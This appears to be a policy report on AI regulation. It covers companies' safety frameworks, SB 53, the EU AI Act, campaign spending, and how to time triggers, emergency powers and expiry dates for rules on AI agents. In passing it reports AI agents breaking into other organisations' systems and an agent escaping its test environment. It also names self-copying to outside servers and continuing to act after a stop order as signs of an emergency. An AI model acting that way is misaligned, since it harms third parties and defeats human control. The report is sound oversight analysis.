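The GDPR also shows how firms behave before a law takes effect. Developers had two years' notice, but their online discussion of the law peaked in the quarter it took effect. The number of new apps began to fall before the start date, while withdrawals of existing apps peaked around it, probably because developers planning a new app can avoid the cost of changing it later, while owners of existing apps gain by waiting. An announced rule on agents would probably influence firms that had not yet automated their payments well before it changed those that had.

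Permits are also much easier to introduce early. California began with a small number of car makers and could deal with each one. New York would have had to license thousands of employers that were already using hiring software. Most payment agents are still in pilots and come from relatively few providers, so a regulator could start with those providers, as California did with car makers.

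## How AI companies respond to rules and to the prospect of rules

The leading AI developers made public safety promises years before any law required them to. Nobody could punish a company for breaking one, so how well companies kept their promises gives lawmakers some idea of what to expect while they wait to regulate.

### How well companies kept voluntary promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to look for dangerous abilities in their models, protect the models' weights from theft, and share information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and tried to answer them from what the companies had published by the end of 2024.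 The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, so a company could have kept its word and still scored badly. Some high scores also mean little, because a company that makes no images or audio automatically passed the questions about watermarking them.

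The scores on individual questions are consistent with companies mostly doing what they had commercial reasons to do anyway. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. However, the study can't show how the companies would have behaved without the commitments.

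At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Eight of the 20 had not published a framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry. But a company that adopted the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies' ignorance of better methods explains only part of the shortfall.

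The wording of the frameworks is a bigger problem for lawmakers than the scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, a promise they can hardly break, and it is often unclear who would decide.

### Why companies loosened their own frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. In two well-known cases, however, the companies cited competition as the reason.

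In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Stelling and colleagues report that several other companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. If every company allows itself whatever the least careful one has done, a single reckless release could lower standards at all of them.

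In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral pledge. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also promised regular reports on its models' risks, some with outside review.

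Supporters of the change can say that the new policy is more honest and gives governments better information. Critics can reply that the pledge was valuable only if Anthropic would keep it under pressure, and the company withdrew it when the pressure grew. Both points seem right to me. Anthropic may still slow down in some cases, since it delayed a training run later that year. But lawmakers who postpone rules on research agents because companies have promised to pause are relying on promises that the companies can rewrite.

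### SB 53 and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 makes companies' own promises binding. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about doing so. The fine is up to $1 million per violation. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

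The first dispute over California's new AI safety law came within weeks. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework linked that class to special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

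OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, though the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI also called its framework's wording "ambiguous". Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode read the same documents and disagreed. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation, and no penalty has become public.

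Whoever was right, the case exposes a weakness in this kind of law. A company that makes precise promises takes on legal risk, and it can avoid most of that risk by making vague ones instead. SB 53 also lets companies revise their frameworks. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law asks companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Lawmakers who want better plans would have to set a minimum standard, as they would under Ball's proposal for auditors.

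SB 53 does have the more modest purpose of producing evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The report recommends better outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Fuller incident information is urgent because the law did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

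Other states are copying the approach before anyone has seen it enforced. New York and Illinois have passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Officials are also using older laws, as when a coalition of state attorneys general told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer protection and data privacy statutes (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

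### Who signed Europe's code of practice

The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose models a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Companies risked little by refusing to sign the code, because they must obey the Act either way and can try to prove their compliance by other means. They also risked little by signing at first, because the AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2026. Whether a company signed is therefore weak evidence of how seriously it took the code. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and their agents still broke into other organisations' systems.

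Enforcement of the EU AI Act has so far consisted of requests for information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter summarised in the newsletter, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example on how much computing power a company uses. Without that ability, the EU would find it harder to justify fining a company for a wrong answer than for refusing to answer.

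### Campaign money and state laws

Companies can also respond to the prospect of a rule by trying to choose who writes it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The following month, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a campaign fund with about $100 million, to promote light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave another $25 million.

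Public First, a network with substantial backing from Anthropic, campaigned for stronger safeguards and opposed a rival network, Leading the Future. The two fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

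By the autumn, Leading the Future was struggling. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) also reports that the group had spent $200,000 on a congressman who was co-sponsoring an AI "kill switch" bill. In November, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina on whom it had spent $4.8 million, its largest outlay in a competitive general election race, lost.

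Gage puts total spending by AI campaign funds at $72.3 million by 6 November. Groups favouring light regulation spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Two of the newer safety and populist funds targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted cryptocurrency and AI funds together and found that their side had lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called.

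The election results don't show that voters were choosing between AI policies in all these races. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so the funds that opposed Republicans were likely to look successful. The results also don't show whether the threat of hostile advertising made some legislators quieter about AI. But they do show that the industry's money could not buy protection from regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

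### Anthropic's draft bill

Developers have also drafted rules themselves. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers in the autumn, and *Politico* published a leaked copy on 16 October.

Anthropic's draft bill sets its threshold for catastrophe at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, close to SB 53's threshold. Nothing agents did in the summer of 2026 came near it. But the draft has separate provisions on containment failures and automated AI research, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

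Hashim's main objections concern what happens when a model looks dangerous:

- **Blocking a release.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin notes that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
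- **Outside evaluation.** Evaluators could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. New York's hiring law shows how little an audit can reveal when the company being audited has so much control over it.
- **State law.** The bill would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so if the federal rules proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

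The draft is hard to reconcile with the company's other statements. In June Amodei wanted federal law to override state laws only in a "surgical" way. A month before the leak, ARI and 19 other organisations had urged the Senate to let states go further than federal law. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by 30 November Amodei was saying a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

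There is a reasonable argument for giving courts a role. American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models, and a company in that position has good reason to want courts to review the government's orders. Mowshowitz thinks this explains the draft. In his view, Anthropic is more afraid that the government will enforce rules against Anthropic than that it will fail to enforce them against everyone. But a court could guard against arbitrary orders while weighing the harm on both sides, and judicial review does not require evaluators to certify themselves.

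### What changed after Amodei's call to slow down

Altman, who had agreed with Amodei's September proposal within hours, said that focusing on safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). He endorsed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but stressed that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Musk and Hassabis had agreed just as quickly, though neither appears to have announced a model delay as a result.

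Two companies reported changing their practices. Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period. It also delayed training by six weeks, mostly to secure the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei writes that the company has also begun working with the outside evaluators it had promised to admit. OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It paused because an agent had escaped its test environment, so it might have done so even if Amodei had written nothing. To judge that claim about cost, outsiders would need to know how long the pause lasted and how much research continued during it.

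On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while AI keeps improving. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each threshold.

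To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at each of *N* points in a text, then

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)*

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. A better model gives the right words higher probabilities and has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute once everyone has agreed on the text and how to divide it into the word fragments that models predict. But it is a poor measure of what an agent can do with a browser, a bank account and eight hours. A company could make an agent much more useful by training it on tasks, without improving its perplexity at all.

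More importantly, the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen if a company broke it. Brockman's signature is also hard to reconcile with his donation to Leading the Future, though he may have changed his mind since. A clearer test of OpenAI's position will be whether it supports a bill that sets a binding numerical limit.

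### Do expected rules slow automation or speed it up?

A company that expects a rule might delay building a system it would soon have to change, or it might hurry to get as much done as possible before the rule takes effect. Which response makes sense depends largely on whether the rule will apply to existing systems.

Suppose the invoice firm that would gain $12,000 a month by dropping its checks must first spend $100,000 redesigning its payment system. If a law will require human review from every firm in six months, the firm would gain $72,000 before the deadline and lose $28,000 overall, so it should leave its system alone. If the deadline is a year away, it would come out $44,000 ahead. If the law exempts systems already in use, the firm has a strong reason to finish before the deadline, even if it had planned to wait another two years, so announcing the law would cause the automation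 it was meant to limit.

Similarly, a cap on research computing, such as the one in SB 27, gives an AI developer a reason to run its largest experiments before the cap takes effect. Anthropic instead delayed its largest experiments in the autumn of 2026, when several such proposals were already under discussion. One company's delay is weak evidence about the industry, particularly when that company was campaigning for a slowdown and selling shares to the public.

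The best data on how developers react to regulation cover model releases rather than decisions about automation. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, although the period ended before the AI Office could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Delays became rarer over time, and no publicly released model was delayed in the first five months of 2026. This suggests that developers can adapt to a rule once they understand it.

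There is almost no evidence on how much human review users of AI models keep, or how much research developers have handed to agents, and model release dates don't reveal either. The experience of app developers before the GDPR suggests that firms adjust new products earlier than existing ones, but it doesn't show whether AI companies would rush to act before a rule takes effect. To find out, officials would need monthly figures on unreviewed actions and research computing from before a bill is introduced until well after it takes effect, ideally with comparable figures from firms the bill doesn't cover. SB 27 would make developers publish how they divide their computing power. If those reports begin only when the cap does, nobody will be able to tell whether developers rushed to act before it took effect.

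## Setting start dates, triggers and expiry dates

Different parts of a law can start at different times. If firms have to report several months before any limit takes effect, officials can see what the firms were doing without it, and the reports are useful even if the limit never takes effect. Legislators can give each limit its own start date or trigger. People who disagree about when limits should begin can often agree to start the reporting now.

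### Powers and reports before limits

SB 27 sets its start dates in the wrong order. Its limits would start on 1 April 2027 but, as Lifland and colleagues point out, independent verification would not begin until 1 October 2028. For 18 months, California would be limiting something that only the companies could measure. If legislators cannot find verifiers sooner, they could at least make companies keep their raw records from the first day, so that a verifier in 2028 can check the figures for 2027.

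The federal SAFE AI Act has a similar problem. The Commerce Secretary's power to order a halt in an emergency would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues call "a very, very long wait". If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of it would begin in December 2028, about a year or more after Lifland and his co-authors expect a superhuman AI researcher. The government evaluators who might notice an emergency would presumably not start work until then either.

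A new regulator needs time to hire people and write standards. Incident reports need much less preparation, so Congress could require them at once and keep the 18 months for the standards.

The White House has moved much faster without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. But Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026) that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. Companies cannot easily prepare for an unpublished framework, and a later president could drop it.

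### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. To comply, companies needed harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the law's general duties into specific requirements. The standards were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the duties.

The Commission's first solution, in November 2025, was a trigger, described in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026). Once the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, the duties would have started six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for systems built into products. Without that confirmation, they would have started anyway, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

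Businesses disagreed about this plan. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start date tied to the standards because small firms depend on them. The technology trade group CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates. Telecoms companies asked for a full year after the standards were in place, which could have delayed the duties for as long as the standards were late.

Legislators kept the two latest dates from the Commission's plan as fixed start dates and dropped the trigger, so the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready in early 2027. In a statement of 29 June 2026, the Council said the new law provides "greater legal certainty" (EEAS, *Artificial Intelligence*).

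The European Commission says the later dates will help ensure that standards are in place before the rules apply. This is a good reason, because firms that do not know how to meet a duty will mostly produce paperwork. The Commission also estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. However, Niestadt notes that it did no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Legislators therefore apparently had no estimate of the harm that 16 more months without the duties might do.

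AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that the Commission should have produced the guidance and standards on time instead of reopening the law. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the consumer federation BEUC, objects that delay undermines the work of businesses that had prepared. BEUC's objection seems the more serious one for future laws. Legislators settled the delay less than five weeks before the original start date, when careful firms had already paid to comply. Firms that had done nothing saved money, so more firms may do nothing before the next deadline.

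Critics who think the Act is too strict were also dissatisfied. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time.

The delay did not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, so the office could question AI companies that summer even though the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished. A legislature that sets a deadline for firms should set an earlier one for its own officials and decide in advance which simpler duties will start if the officials miss it.

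### Capability triggers

A capability trigger puts a rule into effect when a model passes a stated test. Legislators then do not have to guess when a dangerous ability will arrive, but the trigger works only if the test can show whether a model has that ability.

METR's time horizon shows how hard it is to define a capability trigger precisely. Suppose a rule on research agents starts when a model's horizon reaches 24 hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest doubling time, that range spans about 13 months of progress. The rule would start about nine months sooner if the law used the upper end of the range instead of the central estimate, so legislators would have to specify which one they meant.

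Developers can also influence the result if they run or interpret the tests. OpenAI did both the testing and the interpretation in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. An independent tester would help. A latest start date, like the one in the Commission's plan, would also help because a developer that gamed the test could delay the rules only until that date.

Thresholds become outdated too. Under the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act, a regulator could change the bill's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending without a new statute. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) mentions only a power to increase them. As algorithms improve, the regulator would need to lower the computing threshold to cover smaller models.

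Testing also takes time, so a law needs a rule for late tests. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, according to Khan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline for evaluating it. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. If each releases a model every two months, CAISI would have 30 models a year to test. If each model takes a team six weeks, CAISI would need four teams. With only two, nearly half the models would be released untested. If the law instead blocked every model until CAISI had finished, the same staff shortage would delay safe models. Allowing release to a few customers during the wait would be a reasonable compromise.

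### Incident triggers

An incident trigger brings a rule into force after agents have done a stated amount of harm. It suits customer-service agents, whose errors are frequent and mostly small. It is a poor trigger for loss of control over research agents, because the first serious incident could be the one the rule was meant to prevent.

Legislators also have to choose between counting incidents and measuring the rate per transaction. If agents make one harmful error in every million payments, growth from 10 million to 100 million payments a month raises the count from 10 errors to 100, although the agents are no worse. A requirement for human approval should depend on the error rate, because whether each check is worth making depends on how likely an error is. The total matters more when officials decide how many investigators to hire.

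If each report brings a costly rule closer to taking effect, firms have a reason to report less. OpenAI chose not to publish the wiki incident even though no such rule existed. Officials can reduce the problem by taking their figures from random samples and from victims' complaints, and by fining a firm more for hiding an error than for making it.

### Emergency powers

Officials can use emergency powers to stop a model before they have written a rule for the problem. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". A final order would need a full written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to a federal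 court in Washington.

These are sensible protections against an order that never ends. But the order should also cover any successor with the same fault, because a company could release two new models during the first 135 days.

Recognising the emergency would be harder. The bill sets its threshold for a catastrophe about as high as SB 53 does. The Secretary could act on the risk of such an event before it happened, but would have to predict it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises recent state and federal proposals for assuming that somebody can do this, and questions whether anyone has tested the shutdown procedure. Officials could publish examples of evidence that would justify acting, such as a model copying itself to outside servers or continuing to act an hour after a stop order.

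The AI Kill Switch Act deals with part of the second problem. It would require developers to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Its sponsors introduced it within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, but Congress has not passed it.

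### Expiry dates and reviews

An expiry date should make an unnecessary rule easier to drop, but temporary laws often last longer than planned or end at a bad time. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date at the end of 2005. It later made 14 permanent and repeatedly renewed the other two, which lapsed in March 2020.

A useful law can also lapse because of a dispute about something else. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about attacks without breaching competition law, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal.

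The draft Great American AI Act used an expiry date to make a federal override of state law more acceptable. For three years, states could not have enforced laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how models are used. The sponsors wanted a single federal framework. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the override a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from dealing with new harms in a fast-moving field. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but thought the override made it harmful overall.

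The Cato Institute notes that the draft's provisions for CAISI, the federal testing body, would also expire after three years. If Congress did nothing, states would regain their powers at about the time CAISI lost those the bill had given it. It would be safer to begin the override of state laws only when the federal rules are working, and to end it if they lapse. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the sponsors narrowed the override to three functions in July. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place.

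Whether a rule lapses or continues when legislators fail to vote should depend on the rule. An approval requirement for invoices can lapse without much danger. A limit on research agents should continue until legislators vote to end it, because otherwise a missed vote could remove it when it is most needed. A very short duration also makes compliance expensive. A $100,000 review system costs about $4,200 a month if the rule lasts two years, compared with $1,700 if it lasts five.

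Scheduled reviews avoid the risk of an accidental lapse, but legislators can ignore them. The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill, would set up a testing programme to give Congress evidence for later rules. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* welcomes the bill's requirement for a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Congress could still fail to act on that plan, or on what CAISI finds under the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have it track automated research. Under a firmer law, a specified finding would trigger a waiting period 60 days later unless Congress voted against it.

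### How the timetables compare with model releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 before the end of November. That is about one new version every two months.

| Stage | Length | New versions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary emergency order, July FRONTIER Act | 45 days | 0 or 1 |
| Final emergency order before renewal | 90 days | 1 or 2 |
| Writing minimum requirements for safety frameworks, July FRONTIER Act | 180 days | 3 |
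| EU delay for stand-alone high-risk systems | 16 months | 8 |
| Wait for most SAFE AI Act measures | 18 months | 9 |
| Gap between SB 27's cap and independent verification | 18 months | 9 |
| Override of state laws, June federal draft | 3 years | 18 |

Only the emergency orders are about as fast as the model releases. METR's doubling time implies similarly rapid change, with the time horizon increasing 32-fold over 18 months. Detailed technical requirements are therefore likely to be out of date when they take effect, which is a reason to let a regulator update them. This difference in speed matters less for ordinary business errors, because a supplier who loses $5 on each invoice has the same complaint whichever model made the deduction.

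### A schedule for purchasing agents

Suppose a legislature passes a law on purchasing agents in month 0 and puts its payments regulator in charge.

| Month | What starts or ends | Trigger | Who decides | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reports of serious errors within three days; power to demand logs | None | Legislature | Court, against an unreasonable demand |
| 0 | Power to stop one product for up to 14 days | Runaway orders or misdirected payments at three firms | Regulator's duty officer | Judge, within two days |
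| 2 | Automatic stop above a set number of orders per hour | None | Firm proposes the number; regulator can lower it | Tribunal |
| 3 | Monthly samples and planted errors; firms keep a working approval step | None | Legislature | None |
| 6 onwards | Check before every payment by one product | More than 15 wrong invoices in a quarterly sample of 3,000 | Head of the regulator, within ten days | Tribunal, within 45 days |
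| 30 | Public report on errors, costs and catch rates | None | National audit office | None |
| 36 | Power to require checks expires | No vote to renew | Legislature | None |
| 48 | Sampling and reporting duties expire | No vote to renew | Legislature | None |

The trigger is the error rate above which a check is worth making, based on the earlier test. If checking an invoice costs $3 and catches 60% of errors, and an error costs everyone involved a total of $1,000 on average, checking is worthwhile when more than 0.5% of invoices are wrong, or 15 in 3,000. If reviewers catch only 30% of planted errors, the trigger should double to 30 in 3,000. The law would let firms use people or software for the check, as long as the check caught enough planted errors.

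If 20 firms use a product and each samples 50 invoices a month, together they sample 3,000 a quarter. If the product's true error rate is 0.3%, chance alone will set off the trigger in about 2% of quarters. If the rate is 1%, the trigger will almost certainly go off. Products with fewer customers would need larger samples from each customer.

Requiring two bad quarters in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms, but waiting for the second would be expensive. If each firm pays 10,000 invoices a month, three months of unnecessary checks at the 0.3% error rate would waste about $720,000, net of the errors they prevent, while three months without checks at the 1% rate would lose $1.8 million. One bad quarter is therefore enough to trigger checks, unless fewer than about one product in a hundred has a 1% error rate.

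The check would start automatically unless the head of the regulator published reasons against it. One good reason would be that all the errors came from a single firm's badly written contract. The check would stay in force during an appeal. Otherwise providers would appeal just to delay the check, since the 20 firms save $600,000 for each month without checks.

The provider may well have released a new version before the quarter ends. It could then pay for an immediate sample of 3,000 invoices handled by that version, which would take 150 hours and cost about $9,000. If 15 or fewer were wrong, the check would end. But a product with a true error rate of 0.6% has a 29% chance of passing any one sample, and an 82% chance of passing at least one of five. The law should therefore allow one attempt per version, and require providers to show that each new version differs from the last in more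 than name.

While the check is in force, the regulator should sample the agent's decisions before anyone corrects them. Otherwise a good reviewer would make a bad agent look safe, and the check would end too soon.

The sampling duty lasts a year longer than the power to require checks. If the legislature does not hold the vote in month 36, the checks stop, but the regulator will still see whether errors rise and can take the figures back to the legislature.
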